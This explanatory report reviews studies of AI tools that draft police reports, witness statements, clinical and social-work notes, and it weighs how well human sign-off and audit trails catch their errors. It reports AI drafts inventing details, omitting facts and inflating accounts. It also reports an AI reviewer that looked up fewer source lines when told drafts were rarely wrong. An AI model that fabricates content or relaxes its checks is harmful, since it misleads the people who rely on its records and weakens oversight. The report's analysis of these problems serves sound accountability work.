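An English trial came closer to measuring whether software could write down someone else's account. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied the first version of ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police used after video interviews with domestic abuse victims. ADA transcribed the interview and wrote a first-person witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the statement, and the witness signed it.

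The developers' error log includes several invented details. One statement described someone as "a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had given no description. Another said the weather was clear and "there were no obstructions to my view", nearly the same two details that the officers in Milne and colleagues' study had added by hand. A third said a man had "a known history of violence", which the witness had never mentioned and which could harm him far more than a wrong hair colour.

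The evaluation doesn't give an error rate. Its log contains only the errors that people noticed, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird note that spotting an invented detail depends partly on the interviewer's memory. They report that invented details became easier to prevent as the trial went on, but users said the tool often left information out.

ADA and an officer wrote differing accounts of the same interview. In the officer's version, a man asked the witness for money, became aggressive when she refused, and put his hands around her neck but "didn't squeeze". In ADA's version, he was angry because she had locked her phone, and he assaulted her by "attempting to strangle" her. ADA had changed the apparent reason for the attack and made it sound more serious. Elsewhere the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of her hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he took it and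 ended the call.

The evaluation doesn't quote the recording, so the officer could have made some of these errors. Similarly, if an office finds that an AI draft disagrees with a colleague's write-up, at least one is wrong, but the office can't tell which without the original account.

Officers also complained that ADA didn't separate important details from minor ones. It introduced every person and place the witness mentioned and grouped similar offences together instead of recounting events in order. A record of the caseworker's reasons could lose their order and relative importance in the same way.

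The software's statements had fewer grammatical errors than the officers' (an average of 3.9 against 8.8), but they were harder to read and sounded more academic. One used the word "insidious", which the witness hadn't said. A defence lawyer could point to such a word to suggest that the statement wasn't really the witness's own.

Most users thought the software sped up statements, and some said it let them pay more attention to the witness. One officer with dyslexia described the time saving as "huge". But the force's data showed that work increased by an average of 18.5 minutes per incident. For incidents that led to an investigation, calls took six minutes longer and paperwork took 48 minutes longer. Most incidents needed no statement, so the average understates the extra time spent when one was written. The evaluators thought the longer calls might be partly due to more careful interviewing.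 The developers had already produced a revised version of the tool.

### A use-of-force report written with ChatGPT

In all these trials, the software had a recording of people talking. A US immigration agent gave ChatGPT just a short description and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for a report. Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted in a footnote that body-camera footage showed this. The footnote was in her November 2025 opinion on agents' use of force during an immigration crackdown, and the Associated Press reported that it concerned use-of-force reports.

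Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT in this way undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage. She did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error, and the agents could have written inaccurate reports without it.

This is the closest known case to an AI system writing the justification for a decision. In a use-of-force report, the agent has to explain what they saw and why force seemed necessary. A photograph may show a crowd, but it can't show whether the agent felt threatened or considered walking away. If the agent's short description also left this out, ChatGPT could only omit it or make it up. The report could then contain an ordinary justification that the agent never had, and may later help decide whether the agent acted lawfully.

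### Clinical notes

Medical researchers have counted errors more carefully. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked AI-written notes against transcripts of consultations. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes AI note-writing software. The team tested 18 combinations of models, prompts and methods, so the results describe experimental drafts, not notes that doctors had corrected and filed.

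Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented or otherwise unsupported content. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained information that the notes should have included but didn't. The researchers classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of the inventions were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But major omissions still outnumbered major inventions, 286 to 84, because there were far more omissions overall.

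The 1.47% rate is per sentence. If errors were spread evenly, a 30-sentence note would have a slightly more than one-in-three chance of containing at least one. The rates also varied between set-ups, and the researchers reduced major errors by improving the prompts and the steps the software followed. An office should therefore test its own set-up rather than assume it will match the average.

About 30% of the inventions denied something from the consultation, so they are contradictions in the terms used for the caseworker's draft. Another 10% suggested a cause that the conversation didn't support. These are especially relevant to an oversight record because they add reasoning as well as facts.

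A clinical note usually contains both observations and judgements. If a patient says she has had a cough for three weeks, the software has to record an observation. If the doctor thinks asthma is more likely than an infection, the software has to record that judgement, how confident the doctor is, and perhaps why. The patient could correct a mistake about how long she has had the cough, but probably not one about the doctor's reasoning. The overall error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so a tool with a low rate could still be poor at recording judgements.

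Guo and colleagues heard complaints about overconfident drafts, which suggests that this happens but doesn't show how often. A tool tested on how well it records symptoms and medicines therefore still needs a separate test of how well it records doubts and rejected diagnoses.

AI medical scribes do seem to save some time. Adams, in the summary quoted by the ACLU, cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues that found a saving of about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. But clinicians did no less work after hours. Those who used the software had also chosen to use it.

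### Social workers' notes

A social worker's case note is closer to the caseworker's record, because it combines what someone said with a professional's view of what the council should do. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils in England and Scotland about AI tools that transcribe meetings and draft notes. Social workers said the tools saved time and let them concentrate on the people they were meeting.

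They also described serious errors. One said a summary had indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Another described a transcript that turned a child's account of parents fighting into references to fish fingers, flies and trees. Anyone would notice the second error, but a colleague who took over the first case might treat the client as a suicide risk, and the client might not find out why.

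The interviews don't show how common such errors are, because social workers could report only the mistakes they had found and may remember the worst ones best. So the interviews can't show whether the software makes fewer errors than a tired social worker writing up a visit the next day.

The tools mostly worked from conversations with clients, so they have the same limitation as body-camera audio. If a social worker decides on the drive back that a child isn't safe at home, a recording of the visit won't contain that decision or the reasons for it. She would need to dictate an account of them afterwards, as the caseworker did, and the software would need to keep it separate from what the family said.

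### Comparing the results

| Setting | Source | Comparison | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, US | Adams and colleagues | Officers with and without Draft One | None; the trial measured time | No time saved |
| Police reports, US | Adams | 20 AI-assisted reports and 60 others | Supervisors' ratings of accuracy | About the 50th to the 36th percentile |
| Police reports, Axon's tool | *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* | 113 pairs of reports | None; experts rated six qualities | Higher on two by the usual threshold |
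| Police report, Australia | Fradella and White | One draft and the footage | A single error | Threats the woman had denied |
| Witness statements, England | Walley and Glasspoole-Bird | AI and officers' statements | Error log and interviews | Inventions and omissions; no rate |
| Clinical notes | Asgari and colleagues | Drafts and transcripts | Clinicians' checks of each sentence | 1.47% invented; 3.45% omitted |
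| Social work notes, UK | Ada Lovelace Institute | Social workers' experience | Errors recalled in interviews | Serious examples; no rate |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged. A drop in percentile isn't an error rate, and one clinical rate is a share of the note while the other is a share of the transcript. Also, the clinicians checked unedited drafts, whereas the police supervisors rated reports that officers had already had a chance to correct.

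The clinical rates can't be applied directly to the caseworker's record either. The 49,590 consultation sentences include many greetings, repeated questions and small talk that a good note should leave out. Counting them lowers the omission rate without making the note more complete. The caseworker's account has only seven sentences, and nearly all of them matter.

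## Having the decision-maker check the draft

Offices that use drafting software usually rely on the decision-maker to check the draft. The caseworker reads it, changes anything that looks wrong and confirms that the record is accurate. Her account is short, so this wouldn't take long, and her sign-off makes a named person responsible for the record. But the check protects later readers only if people notice mistakes in a text about what they themselves said. The witnesses in McLean's study signed even the statements that contradicted what they had said.

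### How many changes people notice

Psychologists have tested this by secretly altering people's statements and checking whether they notice. In a 2007 experiment by Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson, participants answered questions about a mock crime, and the experimenter made six changes while typing up the answers. Participants then had to search the statement for mistakes. Those who read it aloud caught 71.6% of the changes, but those who listened to the experimenter read it caught only 15% (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, 2017). So a supervisor who reads a draft to the caseworker and asks "Is that right?" is using a very weak check.

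People also miss false details added to their own statements. In *Memory Distrust and Acceptance of Misinformation* (2010), Van Bergen, Horselenberg and colleagues showed 80 members of the public footage of an armed robbery and asked them to describe it about half an hour later. The researchers then added five false details to each person's statement. Participants noticed 55% of the additions when they saw the statement a day later, and 27.5% after two weeks.

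Sagana and colleagues hoped that people would be better at recognising changes to their statements if they typed the statements themselves. Participants watched a short film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop and typed what they had seen. The experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the file, for example by giving a brown-haired bystander red hair. Participants read the altered version and answered questions about it. The researchers then told them in a questionnaire that some people's statements had been altered, and asked whether theirs had.

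| Delay before seeing the altered statement | Participants | Changes made | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 82 | 74.4% | 89.0% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 108 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| A month | 32 | 78 | 37.2% | 53.8% |

The results make the month's delay look slightly worse than it was, because the researchers replaced one of the four details in that experiment with a subtler one. The bystanders "walked away" with their bicycles instead of riding, and participants noticed only 10% of those changes. For the three details common to all the experiments, the published percentages imply that detection still fell substantially, from about 76% to 70% and then 47%. The researchers' analysis of those details also found that a month made a significant difference.

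Ordinary sign-off may catch fewer errors than these figures suggest, because the interviewer asked about every altered detail. If the experimenter had changed the victim's build to normal, the interviewer mentioned it and asked how much she weighed. A caseworker signing off a record has nobody to point out the wrong sentence. However, the caseworker knows to look for mistakes, and the participants didn't.

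*Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* (Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues, 2016) reports a less favourable result. Ninety people walked around a university building for 15 minutes and wrote an account of where they had been. A few days later, an experimenter read out six passages from the account, three of them altered, and asked a question about each. Participants objected to 25 of the 270 alterations (9.3%), and 70 participants objected to none. When a questionnaire later raised the possibility of changes, they identified 31.1% of the alterations. They noticed only one of the 20 changes to times, durations or the order of events, which is discouraging for records that need to show the order in which someone considered her reasons.

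People rarely objected to unaltered passages. Sagana and colleagues counted 23 such false alarms across all three experiments, so an office should take any objection seriously.

All these experiments tested memory for events. The caseworker may remember her own reasons better than a stranger's hair colour, especially if she had to think hard about them. But the altered statements were otherwise in participants' own words, so a changed phrase might have sounded unfamiliar. An AI rewrites nearly every sentence when it drafts the record, so she can't treat unfamiliar wording as a sign of an error.

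### How many errors survive

The caseworker's draft contained an omission, a distortion, a contradiction and an intrusion. Suppose she catches each error with the same probability *d*, and catching one makes her no more likely to catch another. For a draft with *n* errors:

average number left = *n*(1 − *d*)

chance that at least one is left = 1 − *d*ⁿ

If a draft has four errors and the decision-maker has a 75% chance of catching each one, one error survives on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

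| Detection rate | Situation in which researchers found it | Errors left out of four | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Own typed statement, after 48 hours | 1.0 | 68% |
| 71.6% | Reading aloud and looking for mistakes | 1.1 | 74% |
| 55% | False additions, after a day | 1.8 | 91% |
| 37.2% | Own typed statement, after a month | 2.5 | 98% |
| 15% | Listening and looking for mistakes | 3.4 | Over 99.9% |

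To have a 90% chance of removing all four errors, she would have to catch each one more than 97% of the time.

The assumption of independence is probably false, because some caseworkers check more carefully than others. In the extreme case, three quarters of them would catch every error and the rest would catch none. The average number of surviving errors per record would still be one, but only 25% of signed records would contain any, and those would contain all four. The true share of signed records with errors is likely to be between 25% and 68%.

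Some errors are easier to catch than others. After 48 hours, Sagana's participants noticed 88% of the changes to how the attacker pushed the victim, but only 52% of the changes to her build. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, as *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical notes, also finds. The caseworker could correct "documents on file confirm" by reading it and disagreeing, but she could restore the month's suspension only if she remembered it unprompted.

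### What interview researchers know about asking people to check

Interview researchers have a similar practice called member checking, in which they return transcripts, summaries or findings to the people they interviewed. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) traces the debate over the practice to Lincoln and Guba's books of the 1980s. Lincoln and Guba held that a study is credible if it describes or interprets people's experience accurately, and they recommended member checking to make studies more rigorous. Member checking can also help keep researchers who collect and analyse their own data from letting their opinions crowd out the participants'.

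The value of a participant's approval depends on what the researcher sends her. If she approves a transcript, she confirms the words but not the researcher's analysis of them. If she approves a summary of her own interview, she confirms one reading of what she said. If she approves findings drawn from everyone interviewed, she confirms only that the general picture fits her experience. The draft a caseworker checks is closest to a summary of a single interview. An annual report on why staff overrule the system would be closer to a set of findings, and a caseworker's agreement with it would be weak evidence about any one case.

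Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, tracked what interviewees did when they were sent their transcripts. They interviewed 51 government officials, health leaders, experts and campaigners about cancer screening policy in Canada. One of the researchers checked each transcript against the recording, then emailed it to the interviewee and invited corrections. Only 22 people replied, and 16 of them made changes. Some admitted that they hadn't read the transcript carefully because it was so long.

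| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a transcription error or gap | 39 |
| Added a detail they couldn't recall in the interview | 11 |
| Corrected a detail they had got wrong in the interview | 6 |
| Reworded a statement without changing its meaning | 204 |
| Removed a statement | 39 |
| Added a new statement | 43 |

Only about one change in nine brought the transcript closer to the recording. Most of the revised transcripts were less accurate accounts of the conversation than the versions the researchers had sent out. Seven people removed statements, mostly opinions, and two of them removed particularly important or controversial remarks. Hagens and colleagues concluded that the review added little to accuracy. They recommend that a researcher check the transcript against the recording and then ask the interviewee about specific gaps, such as an unclear name.

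Birt and colleagues tried a more demanding version with people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. They wrote a four-page summary of their findings, with quotations and space for comments, asked nurses which patients were well enough to receive it, and posted it to 50 of the 63 people they had interviewed. The covering letter explained that the findings weren't final and asked what people would change. They recorded who replied and analysed the comments together with the original interviews. Twenty-eight people returned the summary, and nearly all of them agreed with nearly everything in it.

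That agreement could mean the findings were right, but Birt and colleagues also cite Estroff's worry that patients may accept whatever a researcher writes, much as they accept a doctor's advice. Staff could easily defer in the same way to official-looking text on their screens.

Others doubt that member checking is worth doing at all. According to Birt and colleagues, Morse objects that analysis moves further from the original interviews as researchers interpret and combine them, so a participant may be unable to confirm the result. This is a fair criticism of asking one caseworker to approve conclusions about a whole office, but it applies less to asking her to check a record of her own reasons. Thomas (2017) reviewed published studies that mentioned member checks and found little evidence that the checks had improved the findings. He still thought the checks were useful for getting participants'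 permission to quote them, or when researchers can't guarantee anonymity. An oversight record usually identifies the decision-maker and may contain her words, so she should see it even if her review catches few errors.

### Corrections and changes of mind

A caseworker who edits the draft may be fixing the software's mistake or improving on what she said. If her office treats both as corrections, the record will include things she only wishes she had said. The office can usually tell which kind of edit it is by checking the recording. If she said it at the time, she is correcting the draft; otherwise, she is changing or adding to her account.

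| What she asks for | What the recording contains | How to log it |
|---|---|---|
| "I hadn't seen any documents" | The same point | Correct the draft and note the time in the recording |
| "The daughter emailed, she didn't ring" | "His daughter rang to tell us" | Keep the original and add a dated correction of fact |
| "The sister has now sent a letter" | Nothing, because it arrived later | Add it with the date, marked as later information |
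| "I was sure it was a loan" | "They probably are" | Keep "probably" and add her later comment with the date |
| "Take out the part about suspending him" | The suspension and why she rejected it | Keep it and note her objection |
| "Stop the payments after all" | "Keep paying" | Open a new decision with its own account |

Changes of mind can be honest, and some are valuable. Two of the people Hagens and colleagues interviewed added substantial new information when they reviewed their transcripts. A caseworker who remembers another reason that afternoon should be able to file it as a dated addition.

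If the decision-maker comments "I was sure it was a loan" after reading a draft that called the payments a loan, she may be sincere, but the draft may have shaped her memory. Dating the comment lets a later reader consider that possibility without accusing her of anything.

The caseworker can tidy the wording of the draft's own sentences as much as she likes, provided she leaves direct quotations alone and keeps words such as "probably" that express uncertainty. Several people in Hagens's study disliked seeing their spoken grammar in print, and most of their edits only tidied it.

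### Errors that flatter the person signing

Even if the caseworker notices the errors that make her look good, she has an incentive to keep quiet. To correct "documents on file confirm", she would have to tell her supervisor that she accepted a claim without seeing proof.

The alibi experiment suggests how much an incentive like this can matter. On the experimenter's instructions, some participants had stolen an envelope of gift vouchers during their walk and were trying not to arouse suspicion. They objected to one of 87 alterations, while the innocent participants objected to 13%. But when asked in the questionnaire which passages had changed, the thieves identified 26%, which was not reliably different from the other groups. They had probably noticed more than they admitted. Sauerland and colleagues offer this explanation, but also suggest that guilty participants may have felt more stress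 and trusted their memories less.

A flattering error can survive even when the decision-maker is honest, because honest people are also subject to choice blindness, which Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018) review in *(Choice) Blind Justice*. The caseworker believed the money was probably a loan, and she usually checks documents. A sentence saying she checked them this time fits her idea of how she works, so she may approve it without asking herself whether she did.

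Self-doubt could have the same effect. In the robbery experiment, people who distrusted their memories accepted more of the false additions than people who trusted theirs. A conscientious caseworker who handles dozens of claims a week might assume that the draft is right about the documents and that she has forgotten them.

No experiment appears to have compared how often decision-makers correct flattering and unflattering errors in records of their own reasons. Researchers could easily test this by adding "She checked the loan agreement" to some practice drafts and "She did not check the loan agreement" to others, where the recording supports neither, and counting the objections to each.

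### Automation bias

People also tend to trust automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes between accepting false AI output and failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. The caseworker would make the first error by approving the invented documents and the second by not noticing that the suspension was missing from the draft.

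*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the bias was severe. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

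Those radiologists were judging difficult images, and deferring to a good tool can be sensible when you are unsure. The caseworker has less reason to defer because she knows more than any model about what she said, so the effect on her should be smaller, at least while she remembers the decision clearly. According to the review, fluent, confident AI writing could strengthen the bias, but none of the studies it covered tested this directly.

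Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that trials of AI software for writing clinical notes have mostly measured time saved and workload. The published evidence doesn't establish whether clinicians catch the errors in these notes, or even whether they really review them. The paper also warns that a note can contain only true statements and still misrepresent the doctor's reasoning through the weight or order it gives them, much as the caseworker's draft played down the hospital stay.

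Review can still help a great deal. *For the record* cites a result in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But many speech recognition errors produce odd words or broken sentences, which are easier to notice than a smooth sentence about documents that nobody opened.

What an office tells its staff about a drafting tool's accuracy may affect how carefully they check its drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. Thirty percent of the drafts contained errors, but when the researchers told the reviewer that 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer lines in the source on average. People may respond differently, but an office would be unwise to tell staff that a new drafting tool is 97% accurate.

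Proper checking also takes some of the time the software saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study based on 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing the replies themselves.

### Better ways to check

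Few of the obvious improvements to sign-off have much evidence behind them, and most of what exists comes from statements about crimes.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reading the draft instead of listening to it | Tested: 71.6% of changes caught, against 15% |
| Checking within a day or two | Tested: higher detection than after two weeks or a month |
| Comparing each claim with the recording | Researchers do this with transcripts; controlled test on AI reviewers only |
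| Blanks that the reviewer must fill | In use; no published test of whether people catch more errors |
| Planted errors | Used to measure detection; proposed for training but untested |
| Restating reasons before seeing the draft | No direct test; a related experiment suggests a risk |

Checking the draft the same day is the easiest change to make, and there is little reason to wait if the software can write the draft in a minute. Sagana and colleagues found almost identical rates after half an hour and after 48 hours, so the evidence doesn't show that checking the same day is better than checking two days later. But people in the robbery experiment missed nearly half of the false additions after only one day, and a caseworker who has handled thirty other claims since Monday has more to confuse than a student who watched one film.

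Comparing the draft with the recording helps most, in principle, because it doesn't depend on memory. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each figure is based on only 25 drafts, but the result is plausible because a reviewer who can't consult the source can judge little except whether the draft sounds right. In the Canadian study, checking the transcripts against the recordings corrected the vast majority of transcription errors before any interviewee saw the transcripts.

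For the caseworker, this means listening to about a minute of audio with the draft in front of her. The software can make this easier by putting a play button beside each quotation. She should also check that the draft contains everything she said, or she might not notice if it leaves out the suspension.

A colleague could do most of this comparison, and would have less reason to overlook errors that flatter the caseworker. But a colleague can't tell whether the caseworker meant what she said or, when the recording is unclear, whether the draft puts her reasons in the right order. The caseworker may use her time best by answering a few specific questions about these points, as Hagens and colleagues recommend for interviewees.

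Compulsory blanks rely on the decision-maker's memory. Axon's software makes officers fill in the blanks and then sign with their full name, and *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* presents both steps as ways to reduce automation bias. The paper reports that users liked the drafts, but not whether they caught more errors. Blanks draw attention to information that the model marked as missing, so the invented documents would have had no blank beside them. An officer who has just filled in several blanks may also feel that the checking is finished.

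An office could test whether decision-makers read their drafts by adding a false sentence to one and seeing whether it is removed before signing. Raka and colleagues suggest training junior doctors in a similar way, using notes on simulated consultations with errors that get harder to spot. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare that with the actual number. They say the proposal still needs testing.

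Planting errors in live records to test caseworkers would be a mistake. Caseworkers would miss some of the errors, and the office would have to find and remove them. Worse, a caseworker who read an invented reason for her decision might come to believe it, like the witnesses in the memory blindness experiments that Scientific American described. Practice cases avoid both problems, although people who know they are in a training exercise will probably check more carefully than they do in their normal work.

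Restating her reasons before she opens the draft would give the caseworker something fresh to compare it with, but recalling an event doesn't reliably protect people from misinformation about it. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) expected recall to help, but found that people who had recalled an event first were more susceptible to misleading information afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this with reasons for a decision. If the caseworker has already recorded an account, playing it back reminds her of her reasons and can't introduce a new version of them.

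The sign-off should describe how the caseworker checked the draft. She could sign "I confirm that this record is accurate" after either a careful comparison or a two-second glance. Someone else can test a more specific statement, such as "I compared this draft with my recording and corrected two statements." A caseworker who has only read the draft should be able to sign a statement that she did only that.

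## What to keep so that the record can be checked later

If a caseworker signs "I compared this draft with my recording and corrected two statements", nobody can check that claim unless the office still has the recording, the draft and a history of the corrections. These are part of the record's *audit trail*, the preserved material that lets someone else reconstruct how the record reached its final wording.

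### What an auditor needs

| Item | Question it answers | In the caseworker's case |
|---|---|---|
| The original recording or note | What did she say about her reasons? | "I haven't seen anything in writing" |
| The untouched first draft | What did the software add, drop or change? | The invented documents were there from the start |
| The instructions, the model's version and everything the model received | What might have led the software to write that? | Whether the model had the claimant's file as well as the recording |
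| Every edit, with its author and time | Who changed the draft, and when? | Whether she or her supervisor removed a sentence |
| The material she had open | What could she have relied on? | She opened the phone record but not the loan agreement |
| The sign-off, with its exact wording | What did she confirm, and how did she check it? | Whether she compared the draft with the recording or only read it |
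| A label showing which words the AI wrote | Whose wording is this? | The quotations are hers and the sentences around them are the model's |

The recording is the most important thing to keep, because an auditor can't measure fidelity without it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* gives an example from tests at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers told an AI system that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. In its report, the system wrote that the victim had refused to go. This reason is plausible, and only someone who still had the input could tell that the system had added it.

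An office has to save the instructions and the model's version when the software writes the draft, because it may not be able to recover them later. The vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone complains, and even the same model can produce different wording on a second run. The Regulatory Review's essay on proof drills also recommends keeping the settings that shaped the system's behaviour and a record of who approved any important change to them. An auditor could then find out when someone told the software to leave out "speculation about system faults", and who approved it.

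The list of documents the decision-maker opened should identify the version of each one, since a colleague may add to the file later. The list can't prove that the decision-maker read them.

A link from each claim in the record to the matching moment in the recording is more useful than a general notice that AI helped to write the record, because readers can't tell from the notice which sentences to doubt. The link is also more useful than labels marking the AI's words, which software can add by comparing the first draft with the final version. These labels show only who wrote the words. A sentence the model wrote may report the caseworker's reason accurately, and a sentence she typed herself may repeat a reason she first saw in the draft.

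Measuring how much a draft was edited is a poor substitute for keeping the material needed to check it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft before they submit it. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences without checking any facts.

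### What happens without the first draft

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on police reports, emails, contracts, software settings and Axon's manuals. At the time, an officer edited the AI's draft in a browser window and pasted the result into a police report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version.

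Most departments would still have had the body-camera footage and the final report, and an auditor could compare the two. But that comparison can't show where an error came from:

| In the recording? | In the first draft? | In the final report? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The software invented it and the officer missed it |
| No | No | Yes | The officer added it |
| Yes | No | No | The software left it out and the officer didn't restore it |
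| Yes | Yes | No | The officer removed it |

Without the first draft, an auditor can't tell whether the software invented a detail or the officer added it, or whether the software left a detail out or the officer deleted it. An officer's addition may be proper, since officers are supposed to add what they saw. Without this information, a department doesn't know whether to retrain an officer, complain to the vendor or open a misconduct case. EFF points out that an officer who lied in a report could blame the AI, and that an honest officer would have only their own memory to show that the software made the mistake.

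Departments also struggled to find out which reports the software had helped write. The logs that EFF found showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but an auditor might have had to search them one officer at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce a list of such reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a sentence naming Draft One at the bottom of each report and could search for those words. Axon was also tracking which reports used the tool, and it exported the data for one Colorado department that was having trouble answering a journalist's request.

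### Axon's reasons and what it has changed

An Axon product manager said on a panel that the company didn't store the original draft "by design". He explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report.

The word-processor argument fails for Draft One reports because, as EFF replies, they have two authors, and the AI's draft is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed. The argument is reasonable for someone revising their own sentences, since the wording an officer abandons shows that officer's own thinking.

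Axon's *FAQ* (2025), written shortly before EFF published its findings, describes a programme in which a language model compares AI drafts with the reports officers submitted and summarises the corrections, deletions and additions, after removing personal details. Axon uses the summaries to improve the product. So drafts could be kept at least long enough to compare them, although a summary without personal details wouldn't help a defendant challenge a particular sentence.

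Axon has since added a feature, announced for December 2025, that saves the first draft. According to the user guide, revised in May 2026, the feature marks the draft as AI-generated and lets authorised staff download it. The software logs each download and deletion. Axon says it added the feature in response to new legislation, and offers it only to American law enforcement. The feature is off by default so that departments can update their policies before the software starts storing drafts.

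The feature solves the main problem EFF found, but the trail still has gaps. The software doesn't save the versions between the first draft and the final report, so if an officer and a supervisor both made changes, an auditor couldn't tell from these drafts alone who changed what. A department can also set the software to delete drafts along with the footage they are based on. Axon advises against this for departments that keep reports longer than footage.

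The most serious gap is the officer's own account. Officers can now describe the incident aloud or type notes before Draft One writes anything, and the software works these details into the draft. This input could show the officer's view before any AI text influences it, but Axon says that the software stores neither the narration nor the notes. The log records only whether the officer provided any. If an officer said "I think he had a knife" and Draft One wrote "he had a knife", the saved draft would make the officer look certain, and nobody could check what the officer had said.

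Other logs have improved. Departments can run a report on how much each officer uses Draft One, and in its July release notes, Axon (2026) announced a single page that combines logs administrators previously had to compare by hand. The logs can also reveal some evasion, such as when an officer relabels an incident to get an AI draft in a department that doesn't allow them for felonies, because both requests appear. But officers can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software makes them sign the acknowledgement, so a missing signature doesn't prove that the report contains no AI text.

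### What hashes and write-once storage can prove

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the saved files. A *content hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing even one letter produces a different one. If the office records the hash of the caseworker's first draft on the day she decides, an auditor can recalculate it a year later. If the two hashes match, the draft is almost certainly unchanged.

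Someone who can alter a file may also be able to replace its hash. The police footage system OmniEye makes this harder by linking the hashes in a chain. In simplified form, Keita and colleagues calculate the hash for each stretch of footage like this:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(source file's hash, position *i*, model's output, time, *hᵢ₋₁*)

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate hashes, and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash. An office could chain the caseworker's recording, draft, edits and sign-off in the same way. If someone later changed "probably" in the saved draft, its hash would no longer match the one stored with the next entry, and the auditor would know where the chain broke.

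OmniEye also keeps the model's original output when a person corrects it. Each correction is a new entry with the old value, the new value, a note and the reviewer's identity, and the software works out the current version by applying the corrections in order. This is a good design for oversight records because the software's mistakes stay visible after someone has fixed them.

*Write-once storage* is meant to prevent tampering rather than reveal it, as hashes do. No one, including an administrator, can change or delete a file until a date the office has set.

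Neither method can show that a file was accurate or complete when the office saved it. If the software invented the documents and the office hashed the draft a second later, the hash would only show that the draft hadn't changed since then. A hash also can't reveal a second recording that nobody saved. Someone who controls the whole chain can change an early entry and recalculate everything after it, or cut off the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks intact. The office can guard against both kinds of tampering by sending the newest hash to an outside body every day. This poses little risk to privacy because the hash doesn't disclose what is in the recording.

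A hash doesn't show who changed a file. Keita and colleagues say that tamper evidence alone isn't enough, and tie each action to a named person so that the person can't later deny it. But the log identifies only an account, and coworkers sometimes share passwords. A hash mismatch also doesn't prove wrongdoing, since converting a recording to another audio format changes its hash but not the words spoken.

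### What the law requires

None of the laws below requires an office to keep everything in the auditor's list, and they mostly concern what the machine did.

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, is the strictest of the American laws discussed here. Since January 2026, a police report written fully or partly by AI must name the program, carry a prominent notice and include the officer's signed confirmation that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from.

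The law doesn't require agencies to log edits, save instructions or record the officer's reasons. A legislative analysis, *Law enforcement agencies* (2025), notes that the State Assembly narrowed the audit-trail requirements before it passed the bill. The audit trail must identify the footage, but the law doesn't require the agency to keep the footage as long as the report. Other rules may require that. If they don't, an auditor could have a first draft and nothing to check it against. The law also covers software that turns an officer's dictation into a report, but it doesn't require agencies to keep the dictation.

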